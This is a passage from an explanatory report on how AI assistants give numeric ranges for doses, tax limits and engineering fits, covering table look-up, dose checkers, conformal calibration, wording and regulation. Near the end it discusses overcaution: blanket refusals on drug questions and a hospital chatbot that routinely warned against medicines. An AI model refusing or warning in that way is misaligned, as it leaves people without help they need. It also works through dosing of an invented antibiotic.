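Many financial questions are about ranges that a law or contract sets, so answering them requires no forecast. Examples include the amount a person may pay into a retirement account, the income that falls into a tax band and the penalty for repaying a loan early.

Suppose the law allows people to pay up to $7,000 a year into a retirement account, or $8,000 if they are 50 or older. An assistant that gives the limit as "$7,000 to $8,000" has merged the limits for two groups. A 40-year-old who pays in $8,000 exceeds the limit by $1,000 and may owe a penalty. A single dose range for patients with healthy kidneys and patients with failing kidneys has the same fault.

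Limits like these often change every year, so an assistant's memory can be out of date. If both limits rise by $500, a 55-year-old who relies on the old figure will save $500 less than the law allows. Even a recent model may be out of date, because its knowledge may end well before the cutoff its developer states. Qian and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B, with a stated cutoff of December 2023, did no better than guessing on financial facts from after mid-2021. *HindsightBench* (2026) reports gaps of up to eight months for other models.

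In *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?*, Bisaha (2026) reports that experts think AI can get the fundamentals of personal finance right but may struggle with more nuanced questions. In *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, Randall (2026) reports research in which major AI models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57% of cases. The two reports are compatible if the research used difficult questions. The 57% figure covers financial questions in general, so it shouldn't be read as the error rate for tax bands or contribution limits.

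Calculating a loan payment takes only arithmetic once the interest rate is known. On a $300,000 loan over 30 years, the monthly payment is about $1,799 at 6% interest and $1,996 at 7%. "About $1,800 to $2,000 a month" is a fair answer for someone who hasn't yet received an offer from a lender. Once the lender has fixed the rate at 6.5%, the assistant should calculate the exact payment, $1,896, instead of giving a range.

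## Looking the value up in an authoritative table

Dose limits, machining fits and tax bands are already set and written down, so an assistant can look them up in an authoritative table instead of remembering them. Such a table is a maintained source, such as a drug label, a hospital's list of approved doses or the limits in a standard. In one large trial on clinical calculations, giving models a purpose-built calculator for each task cut wrong answers by more than 80%. Many of the remaining errors in such systems come from what goes into the look-up, such as a wrong patient detail, the wrong row or an outdated table.

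### The steps

1. Recognise what kind of range the question needs. Dose limits and laboratory reference ranges are in tables, but next year's return on a stock isn't.
2. Collect the fields that select the row. For a dose these might be weight, age and kidney function, and for a fit, the nominal size and the tolerance code. Both also need the edition of the table, and often the country.
3. Query the table with those fields.
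4. Do any arithmetic in a calculator or a script, not in the text of the answer.
5. Check the units, and compare the result with hard limits that no valid answer should cross.
6. Show the row, the source and its date next to the numbers.
7. If a required field is missing at any point, stop and ask for it, or pass the question to a qualified person.

*Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, a review of medical AI agents, also recommends that validated tools do the calculation while the language model chooses the tool and explains the result.

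### One question worked through

Suppose a 70-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg asks how much quelarin, an invented antibiotic, she should take. Her latest blood test showed 0.9 mg/dL of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove. The drug's label has three rows for adults.

| Kidney function | Dose | Maximum single dose |
|---|---|---|
| 60 ml/min or more | 8 to 10 mg per kg every 12 hours | 800 mg |
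| 30 to under 60 ml/min | 5 to 6 mg per kg every 12 hours | 480 mg |
| Under 30 ml/min | 2 to 3 mg per kg every 24 hours | 240 mg |

The assistant has her weight but must calculate her kidney function. A common method, the Cockcroft–Gault formula, uses age, weight, creatinine and sex:

(140 − 70) × 60 ÷ (72 × 0.9) × 0.85 ≈ 55 ml/min

So the middle row applies. For her weight of 60 kg, 5 to 6 mg per kg is 300 to 360 mg every 12 hours, which is under the maximum.

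The factor of 0.85 applies only to women. If the assistant doesn't know the patient's sex and leaves the factor out, it calculates her kidney function as 65 ml/min and gets a dose of 480 to 600 mg from the top row. This dose is at least 60% too high, but it is within that row's 800 mg maximum, so checking it against the maximum doesn't reveal the error.

A unit error would have the opposite effect. Many laboratories outside the United States would report the same creatinine as about 80 µmol/L. If a script reads 80 as mg/dL, it will calculate her kidney function as below 1 ml/min and select the bottom row's dose of 120 to 180 mg once a day, which is too little to treat the infection. A rule that rejects any creatinine above, say, 30 mg/dL would catch this error.

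A good reply would give the range of 300 to 360 mg, the table row it came from, the label's country and date, and the details the assistant used. She could then notice a wrong weight, and a pharmacist could find the row in seconds. If she hadn't had a blood test, the assistant should say that it needs one to choose a row. It shouldn't pick the top row just because most people have healthy kidneys, or merge the rows into "2 to 10 mg per kg".

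*System Architecture and Operational Principles for a Configurable Clinical Decision Support System* describes dosing software that replaces a missing patient value with a default, usually the median, instead of stopping. The default is reasonable for a typical patient but dangerous for one whose actual value is unusual.

### Calculators and generated code

*Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations* compared three aids over 10,000 trials: retrieved documents, a tool for running code, and calculators for specific tasks. The calculators helped most, reducing wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% for GPT-based models and from 88% to 16% for Llama-based models.

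Running code doesn't help much if the formula is wrong. Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, tested this on 1,100 cases that needed 55 calculators. They wrote 22 of these by hand, which covered 440 cases. When a mid-sized open model found the patient's values in the notes and passed them to these calculators, 97.5% of the answers on those 440 cases were right. When the same model had to recall the formula and write its own program, only 57.6% were right.

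A computer did the arithmetic both times, so the gap must come mostly from misremembered formulas and wrong inputs. When the researchers supplied the formula and the correct values, the model's programs were right 98.6% of the time.

The hand-written calculators gave no answer to the other 660 cases. None of the 22 was a points-based score, and such scores may be harder to get right. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues recommend a verified calculator where one exists, a generated program where it doesn't, and no answer where neither is trustworthy.

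Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, automated more of the work. GPT-5.5 wrote each calculator from published rules, and the system tested each one on eight past cases. A much smaller model then read each patient's notes and filled in a form listing the required fields and their allowed units. The final answer was right in 86.7% of cases, 24 percentage points more than the best result from prompting with one worked example.

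The small model filled in 97.5% of the fields correctly. Each calculator needs about six fields, so if errors are independent, all six will be right only about 86% of the time, which is close to the whole system's score. Better arithmetic would therefore add little, and the most useful improvement would be in reading the notes.

The form's handling of missing information is also a weakness outside hospitals. The model had to leave a field empty if the notes didn't support a value, but for yes-or-no fields it had to enter "no" when the notes didn't mention the condition. Assuming "no" is fair for a thorough hospital note, but a patient who doesn't mention kidney disease in a two-line question may still have it.

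The assistant must also choose the right calculator and use it. *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support* (Wan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models and people chose the calculator that suited a given case. OpenAI's o1, the best of nine models, chose correctly on 66.0% of 100 questions, while two human annotators averaged 79.5%. The *MedMCP-Calc* benchmark (2026) gave models a database, a search tool and Python, but GPT-5 ran Python only 0.06 times on average. Models that reason before answering generally used such tools less without doing noticeably worse, so low tool use isn't necessarily a fault. But a developer who wants every dose to come from a calculator can't let the model decide whether to use one.

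### Retrieval from documents

Retrieval gives the model relevant passages, and the model then has to find the rule and apply it. Retrieval is easier to build than a calculator for every drug, but it gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

*Don't stop the heart* tested GPT-5-chat on 20 cases of low potassium, where a small dosing error can fatally disturb the heartbeat. Adding a clinician panel's guideline to the prompt raised the model's accuracy from 45% to 65%. The model expressed high confidence in every answer, with or without the guideline, so a doctor couldn't use its confidence to find the 35% that were still wrong.

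Supplying the rules can also make a model more likely to overlook missing facts, as the painkiller questions showed. Kousar and colleagues found that a checklist offset much of this effect. With the label's rules alone, GPT-5.4-mini recognised 33.3% of the questions that were unanswerable from the facts given, and it approved 28.9% of the forbidden doses. When the prompt also included a checklist covering timing, earlier doses and missing facts, it recognised 71.4% of those questions and approved 14.9% of the forbidden doses. Its overall accuracy fell from 65.7% to 60.4%, but the improvements probably justify that loss.

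The most realistic retrieval trial used the records of 331 patients with pneumonia at two Beijing hospitals. In *Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models similar past cases with their prescriptions, passages from treatment guidelines, and rules that doctors had written about matters such as kidney function. They scored each recommended drug and dose from 0 to 1 against a regimen that two physicians had approved. For the 98 patients at the second hospital, DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 0.31 without any of these to 0.85 with all three.

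At the first hospital, the full system scored 0.75. It scored 0.71 without the guideline passages, 0.65 without the doctors' rules, and 0.59 without the similar cases, so much of the benefit came from seeing what doctors had given to similar patients. The physicians who prepared the answer key started from the hospitals' own prescriptions, so the score partly measures agreement with local habits.

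Physicians reviewed 45 of the system's errors and judged two of them potentially unsafe. In both, the system took too little account of kidney or liver function, even though it had the blood results and rules about them. The records didn't contain reliable body weights, so the trial provides little evidence about doses that depend on weight.

A medical search tool isn't always better than a general model. OpenEvidence had the highest agreement with the literature in the kidney study. But researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, found that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed it and another clinical tool, according to eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. Some of the exam questions may have been in the general models' training data, and OpenAI created one of the benchmarks.

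### A database of doses

A drug database stores each dose in a structured entry, so a system can return the number exactly as the database's editors entered it. *How Doximity Ask Answers Clinical Questions* (Mullie, 2026) describes such a system from Doximity, an American company that sells AI tools to hospitals. The assistant gets doses from fixed tools and a structured database instead of the model's memory. Doximity removes old guidelines when new ones replace them, and the assistant is supposed to decline when it finds no acceptable evidence. The company also counts refusals made despite sufficient evidence, which is sensible because an assistant could otherwise look safe by refusing everything.

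In October 2026 Doximity released a study in which its new dose verification tool outperformed general AI models, as Hughes (2026) reports in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*. The company says the general models' doses are full of errors. Doximity has a commercial interest in this result, and Hughes describes the study as its latest attempt to stand out while large AI companies move into healthcare.

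The result is plausible, since purpose-built calculators also beat unaided models in the university trials. But the size of the advantage depends on the choice of drugs and patients, whether the general models could search, and where the correct answers came from. If the answer key came from the same references as the tool's database, for instance, the comparison would favor the tool. A test by an outside group, with its own cases and answer key, would be much stronger evidence.

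Other evidence about Doximity's assistant is limited. In a blinded audit that Mullie describes, physicians rated it 4.6 out of 5 on average across 50 real conversations, but that average doesn't rule out a dangerous dose in one of them. The assistant also came first in the NOHARM safety study, according to Fortune (2026), but the chief executive of its rival OpenEvidence disputed the score and implied that Doximity had asked for a re-test.

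The same study found that 76.6% of the harmful errors across all the systems it tested were omissions. A reader can get the correct dose from a database and still not know that the drug is dangerous with something else they take, so the look-up has to include the warnings attached to the row as well as its numbers.

### Checking the number afterwards

A separate checker compares the assistant's number, however it was produced, with stored limits before the user sees it. Hospitals have used this design for decades to check doses that doctors enter. Checkers often have two limits, a soft one that triggers a warning and a hard one that blocks the entry.

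Hospital experience suggests that dose checkers find real problems. *A clinical decision support system promotes the appropriate use of drugs* describes DoseChecker, which screened 28,528 prescriptions for drugs that can build up in or damage failing kidneys. It flagged 2,859 of them (10%). Pharmacists raised 1,163 of these alerts with doctors, who agreed to change the dose in 75% of those cases.

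About 30% of DoseChecker's recommendations were to increase the dose. Doses that were too low were the most common problem in *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, a pilot trial of alerts for two blood thinners. A checker that stores only maximum doses would miss all of these low doses.

However, doctors overrode between 82% and 96.8% of dose warnings in the studies that *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviewed. Reviewers judged 43.9% to 88.8% of these overrides appropriate, so many of the warnings were unnecessary, but doctors also overrode many that they should have heeded.

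Fewer and better rules may help. *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals* reports an override rate of only 15% for a system that raised 18,666 alerts on 2.7 million orders, or about one alert per 147 orders. One rule, on how much fluid to use to dissolve a stomach medicine, accounted for 44% of the overrides. Doctors overrode its alerts 98% of the time, so the rule was probably wrong for that hospital.

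Designers have also tried to make warnings harder to dismiss by reflex. A system for children's doses described in *Using a computerized provider order entry system* makes the doctor retype an out-of-range dose, which guards against a mistyped digit. In China, a dose-checking system for children approves mildly unusual doses after a brief notice but brings in a pharmacist for the most serious alerts.

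An AI assistant can't dismiss a warning if the developer puts the checker outside the model and makes it block the answer. This is an advantage over the hospital version, but a hard block also stops unusual doses that a specialist has good reason to prescribe, so the system needs a way to send those cases to a person.

A checker's accuracy depends on its limits and the patient details it receives. In the quelarin example, a checker that has only the 800 mg maximum would accept 600 mg for a woman who should take at most 360 mg. In a Swiss survey, *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, doctors reported missing dose checks and a system that accepted dangerously high doses for newborns. Staff may not know about such gaps. In *Implementation of medication alert systems and pharmacist satisfaction*, only 8 of 35 hospitals said that their manuals clearly specified what their main alerts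 covered.

Language models can also check for errors. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* covers 91 prescribing errors. Pharmacists working with a retrieval-based model were 1.5 times as accurate as pharmacists alone at detecting errors that could cause serious harm, but their overall accuracy was only 61%, so a model is better as an addition to fixed limits than as a replacement for them.

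### A plain link to the source

The simplest design shows users the table and lets them read the value themselves. Doximity offers this too. When a clinician types the first letters of a drug's name, its assistant displays one of more than 3,200 reviewed drug summaries, with no AI-written text.

If the assistant displays the table itself, the model can't have made up the numbers in it, but the reader has to find the right value. A pharmacist will do this well, while a parent with a feverish child may not notice that the table has separate columns for drops and syrup.

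Some hospital systems link to a dosing reference and help the user choose the right row. Doses for children with obesity may depend on actual weight, ideal weight or a value between the two. The records system in *A Quality Initiative to Improve Appropriate Medication Dosing in Pediatric Patients* preselects the appropriate weight where it can and puts a link to the dosing guideline in the order. An assistant could similarly open the label at the right row and let the user confirm it.

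### Fits and contribution limits

There is much less evidence for look-up in engineering and finance. The machining and 3D-printing studies described earlier had models read values from documents, but neither tested whether an assistant can find the limits for a fit.

A fit should be easier to look up than a dose, because the nominal size and the code are usually enough to select the row. The main risk is choosing the wrong row when a size falls on the boundary between two bands. Each band in the ISO table excludes its lower limit and includes its upper one, so a 30 mm shaft belongs in the 18 to 30 mm row, not the 30 to 50 mm row. A script can apply this rule consistently. It can also check that a sliding fit always leaves some clearance, which would catch a press fit given by mistake but not limits from a neighbouring row.

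The fields needed to look up a retirement contribution limit include the type of account, the saver's age and the tax year. The year is easy to get wrong because Americans can contribute to an individual retirement account for a given tax year until the tax deadline the following April. Someone who asks in March how much they can still contribute may mean either of two years, so the assistant should ask which one or give both limits with their years.

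### Where look-up fails

Models pick wrong rows even when given the right table. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues examined the remaining errors in their generated programs and found scores taken from the band next to the correct one and unnecessary unit conversions. Such errors are hard to notice, as with the 25 mm fit.

The people who build the table also make mistakes. The same researchers checked the 55 formulas they had given the models and found that 28 were wrong or incomplete, including ten that couldn't produce the expected answer. They corrected the formulas and reran the tests. A look-up tool built without such a check could give every user the same wrong number.

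Old editions cause subtler errors. There were concerns about the version, use or coefficients of 16 of the 55 calculators, and current guidelines had replaced four of them. The benchmark still counted the old results as correct, so a high score doesn't show that a system is up to date. The newest edition can also be the wrong one. If a drawing refers to a 2010 standard, the part has to meet the 2010 limits.

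Reputable sources can disagree. The general daily maximum for paracetamol is 4,000 mg, but Kousar and colleagues note that the American labels set lower limits of 3,250 mg for Tylenol Regular Strength and 3,000 mg for Extra Strength. An assistant that looks up the ingredient instead of the product will approve doses above the limit on the label. In the potassium study, 54 outside clinicians agreed with the guideline's recommendation in only about two-thirds of the cases. When sources differ this much, the assistant should name the one it used and say that others differ.

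Many engineering standards cost money, and an assistant without access may take the limits from a free copy on a supplier's website. That copy may contain a typing error or come from an older edition. The answer should cite the copy, because citing the standard itself would wrongly imply that the assistant had checked it.

A citation can also make a wrong number more convincing. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW School of Pharmacy, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence, which cites medical literature, gave a dangerously high dose of a heart drug. It also answered a question about miscarriage with research that didn't apply. A busy doctor who sees a real paper cited beside the dose may not open it. Models, too, can be misled by a credible-looking source. *Mount Sinai study reveals AI's 47% error rate with fake docs' notes* (HealthLeaders, 2026) reports that, in tests of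 20 models, false information misled them more easily in realistic doctors' notes than in social media posts. A retrieval system that finds an official-looking page with a wrong number may therefore repeat it.

Some patients don't match any row in a dosing table. For the toddler on intensive dialysis whom Hambrick and colleagues described, the nearest row might be for an older child or less intensive dialysis, and its dose could be far too low. A look-up system should report that it found no matching row and refer the question to a specialist.

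## Correcting, wording or withholding a range when no table exists

No table lists next year's return on a stock or the day a patient will leave hospital. For estimates like these, a developer can correct the assistant's intervals based on its past errors, and the assistant can word a range carefully or decline to give one.

Correcting a range by widening it is appropriate only for intervals that express an estimate. Widening a dose range or machining tolerance makes it no safer to act on, because the wider range includes values that the rule forbids.

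### Widening an interval by past misses

Conformal prediction widens a model's intervals by an amount learned from questions whose answers the developer already knows. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, keeps those questions separate from the ones users will ask. On a logarithmic scale it works like this:

1. Collect past questions of the kind that users will ask, and get the assistant's 90% interval for each.
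2. Take the natural logarithm of both ends of each interval and of the true answer.
3. Calculate each miss, which is how far the answer lies outside its interval. An answer inside the interval gets a negative miss, equal to minus its distance from the nearer end.
4. Sort the misses from smallest to largest. With *n* past questions and a 90% target, pick the one in position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up.
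5. Subtract that miss from the logarithm of each new interval's lower end, add it to the logarithm of the upper end, and convert back to ordinary numbers.

For an interval from *l* to *u* and a true answer *y*, the formula for step 3 is:

miss = the larger of (ln *l* − ln *y*) and (ln *y* − ln *u*)

Suppose a developer has 99 past questions. Since 0.9 × 100 is 90, the correction is the 90th smallest miss. Say this is 0.4, which is about the miss for an interval of 10 to 20 when the true answer is 30. Adding 0.4 to a logarithm is the same as multiplying the number by e^0.4, or about 1.49. A new interval of 10 to 20 therefore becomes about 6.7 to 29.8:

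lower end = 10 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 6.7

upper end = 20 × 1.49 ≈ 29.8

The same correction turns a range of 10 to 20 million into 6.7 to 29.8 million. Without logarithms, a correction learned from answers in the millions would be far too large for an answer in single digits. Logarithms don't work for quantities that can be zero or negative, such as stock returns. For returns, the developer would add and subtract percentage points instead.

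If the original intervals were too wide, the chosen miss is negative and the correction narrows them. A developer can also correct each end separately. This would have suited GPT-4o's stock ranges, because most of their error was at the high end.

### What the guarantee covers

If a new question is of the same kind as the 99 old ones, its miss is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The corrected interval contains the answer if the miss is among the first 90, which has a 90% chance of happening. This holds even if the developer doesn't know why the model is overconfident. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives general bounds, which put average coverage between 90% and 91% for 99 questions.

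For a 99% target, the developer needs at least 99 past questions, because with fewer the formula gives an infinitely wide interval. Coverage also depends on which questions happen to be in the set. With 99 questions and a 90% target, long-run coverage can easily be three points above or below the target.

Sheng and colleagues tested nine conformal methods on models that grade text. Some of their data sets had only about 200 examples, half of them used for calibration. When GPT-4o mini graded reasoning in these sets, one method's 90% intervals contained only 69% to 79% of the human ratings. Another method's intervals contained 95% to 97%, but they were 3.0 to 3.8 points wide on a 1-to-5 scale, so they excluded very few possible ratings.

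The guarantee fails when new questions differ from the old ones, as happened with steel data from a new source. A correction learned from trivia questions likewise gives no assurance about a range for a bolt's strength.

The guarantee also doesn't apply to any one patient. Suppose a hospital corrects an assistant's ranges for how long patients stay after a hip operation. The corrected ranges could contain the true length of stay for 95% of routine patients but only 70% of frail ones. If one patient in five is frail, the average is still 90%, and a frail patient's family would see the same "90%" as everyone else. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that an exact guarantee for a single input is impossible without strong assumptions.

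The hospital could calibrate on frail patients separately if it had enough past cases. It could also let the correction vary with the question. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on text about inventions and landmarks. An ordinary correction learned from both categories together met the target on average but not within each category, while the adaptive version came much closer to the target in both.

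### Corrections tested on FermiEval

*LLMs are Overconfident* reports that a conformal correction learned from 500 separate questions raised the average coverage of the models' 99% intervals from 65% to about 99%. GPT-4o-mini's interval score fell by 54%, from 238 to 109 (lower is better). Across the three models, scores improved by an average of 59% at the 99% level but only 25% at the 90% level.

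A score of 109 is still very poor. FermiEval measures width in powers of ten, so an interval that always contained the answer would have to span 109 powers of ten to score that badly. The corrected intervals must be extremely wide, miss by a lot when they miss, or both. The correction makes the 99% label accurate, but it can't add information missing from the model.

The researchers also built intervals without using past questions, from GPT-4o-mini's own probabilities for each power of ten. They added the most likely values until their combined probability passed the requested level, which raised coverage to 85% at the 90% level and 89% at the 95% level. The interval score improved at the 95% and 99% levels but worsened from 27.9 to 33.3 at the 90% level, where the extra width added more to the score than the avoided misses removed. The researchers couldn't try this method with the other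 two companies' models because their interfaces didn't provide enough probabilities.

The researchers also propose a quantile method but report no test of it. The method would involve asking for the same 90% interval many times, then taking the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends.

### Asking several times

A user can ask the same question several times and see how much the answers vary, but little variation may only mean that the model repeats itself. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) compared people's ratings with a model's. For sentences with "only", the model's responses were all identical, so a range based on them would have had no width. Raising the model's randomness setting hardly changed this. One model's answers vary mostly because of noise around a single judgement, rather than because of differences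 of opinion, as people's do.

*LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) notes that repeated answers can also be correlated, and it used a separate request for each answer to reduce this. Asking again within one conversation probably makes the correlation stronger, because the model can see its earlier answer.

*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) describes a way to predict the spread of a model's answers from its internal activity, without asking it the same question repeatedly. For two Llama models, the 90% intervals contained 90% to 92% of the answers the model itself would give. This takes less computing than repeated sampling, but if all those answers are wrong, the interval will be wrong too.

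Asking for several estimates in one reply takes even less effort, but it doesn't reliably help. In an example from *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2% probability that a keen birdwatcher drove a truck for a living and belonged to a birdwatching club. When asked for five weighted estimates, it gave values from 0.5% to 5%, which averaged 1.9%. In a separate experiment, asking for weights as well as several estimates raised three measures of error by 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points. Jhang tested probabilities, not intervals, but the five estimates would depend on one another just as much if they were doses or prices.

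Repeated answers are more useful as raw material. A developer can turn their spread into a starting interval, then widen it by past misses.

### Training models to give calibrated answers

Training can remove useful spread from a model's answers. If the reward depends only on how close each answer is to the truth, a model does best by giving the same best guess every time. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2026) instead scores 12 answers to each question as a group, rewarding closeness to the truth and penalising answers that bunch together. Suppose the truth is 5 and a model answers 3, 4 and 8. The 8 is furthest off, but it gets a higher reward than the 3 because it is the only answer above 5.

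Researchers trained a small open model to predict the speed and memory use of programs and the properties of molecules. After the same recalibration for every method, coverage of the 90% intervals was off by an average of 3 percentage points with their method, 15 with ordinary fine-tuning and 42 with a reward only for closeness to the true value. The model's predictions also became more accurate. The tasks were narrow, and some had thousands of training examples, so the result may not carry over to a general-purpose assistant.

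Other researchers have trained models to state better probabilities. The reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) gives one point for a correct answer, then subtracts the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For a wrong answer, the penalty is 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.25 at 50%. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared several such rewards on 965 new forecasting questions. Every trained version had a lower calibration error than the original model.

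Qin and Andriushchenko suggest using their interval score as a reward in the same way, which would train models directly on ranges. But correcting the output afterwards may work as well as retraining. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a separate calibrator that beat fine-tuning for forecasts. It also calls for a comparison with equal data and computing power, because it's hard to tell which method works better without one.

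### What a better prompt can do

The easiest way to improve a range is to ask for a specific confidence level. In Qin and Andriushchenko's forecasting test, asking for a 90% interval raised coverage by about seven points and improved the interval score from 11.4 to 7.3 for GPT-5.4 and from 10.7 to 7.0 for Claude Opus 4.6. Because this score penalizes width as well as misses, the improvement means the added coverage outweighed the extra width. Background information generally helped too, so a user asking about next year's sales would probably get a better range by including last year's figures.

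Renda and colleagues asked GPT-4o and o4-mini for estimates in different ways, such as having them name a distribution directly or list five percentiles. They also varied the general instructions and the amount of randomness or reasoning. None of these changes made much difference. More elaborate prompts also barely improved GPT-4o's ranges for stocks.

A more promising approach uses the finding that models are more confident in their own answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented a model's answer as if the user had written it, then asked the model how likely it was to be right. This improved calibration by up to 26% without retraining. A user could open a new conversation and write, "I estimate 80 to 100 kg. How likely is that to be right?" The study tested single answers, not ranges, so whether this helps with ranges is still a guess.

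### Wording a range

A range is easier to use if the reader knows its confidence level and the assumptions behind it. Suppose someone asks how long their mother will be in hospital after a hip operation. The numbers in these answers are invented.

| Approach | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| State the level and the assumption | "Two to six days, with about 90% confidence, assuming this was a planned replacement." |
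| Ask for the missing fact | "Was the operation planned, or had she broken her hip? The stay is usually longer after a break." |
| Give the condition that would void the range | "Two to six days. If she gets an infection, this range no longer applies." |
| Decline | "I can't estimate this without knowing more about her condition. The ward team can." |

The assistant should ask a clarifying question when the answer would change the range a lot and the user probably knows it. When the effect is small, it can make an assumption instead. When GPT-5.1 forecast Montreal's population, it handled the ambiguity well by giving a range for the metropolitan area and offering to redo it if the user meant the city proper.

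A condition attached to a range, such as "unless you have kidney disease", protects only readers who can tell whether it applies to them, so it doesn't help someone whose kidney disease is undiagnosed. If the developer has never compared the assistant's 90% intervals with real outcomes, adding "90%" to a range does little more than make it seem precise.

Models often leave such details out. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews research showing that models use few hedging words. In one study it covers, models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious, which is when a patient may most need the explanation.

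General warnings are a poor substitute, and their frequency varies widely between tests. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), a test of 41 models on mental health questions, 85% of 35,055 replies recommended seeing a professional. Only 11% included a disclaimer that the model wasn't qualified to give medical advice, rising to 21% for questions about medication. *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI*, an article from the Petrie-Flom Center, Harvard Law School's health law centre, cites a fall in medical disclaimers from 26% of answers in 2022 to under 1% in 2025. The results may differ because mental health questions are sensitive.

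### Whether users heed the uncertainty

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's uncertainty, shown as one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words. Everyone could open the links provided or search the web.

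| Uncertainty shown | Correct final answers | Agreed with the AI | Opened a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 67.4% | 55.7% |
| Whole answer | 61.7% | 65.7% | No significant change |
| Each step | 64.6% | 66.9% | 31.8% |
| Each word | 64.8% | 73.0% | No significant change |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more, and scoring each step made them check less, perhaps because the detail itself felt like a check. Scoring the whole answer made people less confident in their own answers.

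The model's confidence scores were often too high when its answers were wrong, so they gave people little help in spotting the errors. These results therefore don't show that people would ignore good information about uncertainty. A corrected interval might help more, but that would need its own experiment.

How an assistant words its uncertainty can also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than "there is an uncertainty, but..." did. An assistant that says "I don't know her kidney function" may get more attention than one that says "individual factors may vary", and it tells the reader what to find out.

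Standard disclaimers may have little effect. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, surveyed 52 people and found no significant difference between disclaimers in different positions. Some participants took a warning about AI errors as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more. This is weak evidence, partly because the sample was small. It also isn't clear what the ratings measured, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 among those who saw a bold one.

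### When declining does harm

An assistant that declines to give a range can't give a wrong one, but the person still has to decide what to do. The Petrie-Flom Center's article argues that refusing all questions about drug interactions drives people to less reliable sources. Some people ask a chatbot because they feel too ashamed to ask a doctor, so "see a doctor" may not help them. The article doesn't measure how many people turn to those other sources, which largely determines whether refusing is safer.

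Suppose answering a question would harm 2 of every 100 people who ask it. If the assistant refuses, some of them will ask a pharmacist and come to no harm, while others will follow a forum post that harms one reader in ten. If 20 of the 100 use the forum, 2 will be harmed, the same number as if the assistant had answered. Refusing is therefore worse than answering if more than 20 use the forum, and better if fewer do.

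Too much caution can also affect people who do see a doctor. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment at a Chinese hospital in which randomly chosen patients were given access to a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot routinely warned against medicines, especially antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without such warnings. Patients with access were less satisfied and less likely to follow their doctor's advice. Lower compliance isn't always harmful, since doctors can overprescribe antibiotics and some of the warnings may have been right, but patients who skip a medicine they need are worse off.

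An assistant can withhold a number and still help. Someone who asks how much of a sedative is safe after drinking may need to know that the combination can stop their breathing, which symptoms require an ambulance, and how to reach a poison centre.

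## Rules, professional duties and liability

Developers mostly decide whether an assistant looks up a dose, widens a forecast or declines to answer. No law in the United States, Britain or the European Union appears to set a minimum for how often a general chatbot's ranges must contain the true value. Most of the relevant rules bind someone else, such as the maker of a medical device, the engineer who signs a drawing or the bank that trades on a forecast.

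### Medical software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Software is a device under federal law if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, but a 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from January, explains how the agency reads the exemption. The software must meet four conditions:

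1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as the stream of readings from a glucose monitor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's judgement and doesn't replace or direct it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

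For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that the software identify its inputs, explain its method in plain language, describe its data and validation results, and point out missing or unexpected values. For the invented antibiotic quelarin, that would mean showing the kidney function used to select the row, and warning the doctor if the patient's sex was missing. The FDA doesn't think software for urgent decisions can meet this condition, because the professional has too little time to check.

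The FDA's exemption for some software favours assistants that look doses up. Its examples of exempt software include tools that advise professionals on a prescription drug in line with its current label, and tools that flag test results outside a range the laboratory has set. When a model answers from memory, its account of where the numbers came from is unreliable, which leaves the doctor little to review.

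The third condition discourages developers from offering a single regimen when specialists would accept several. Software that gives one specific treatment fails the condition and remains a device, although the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate.

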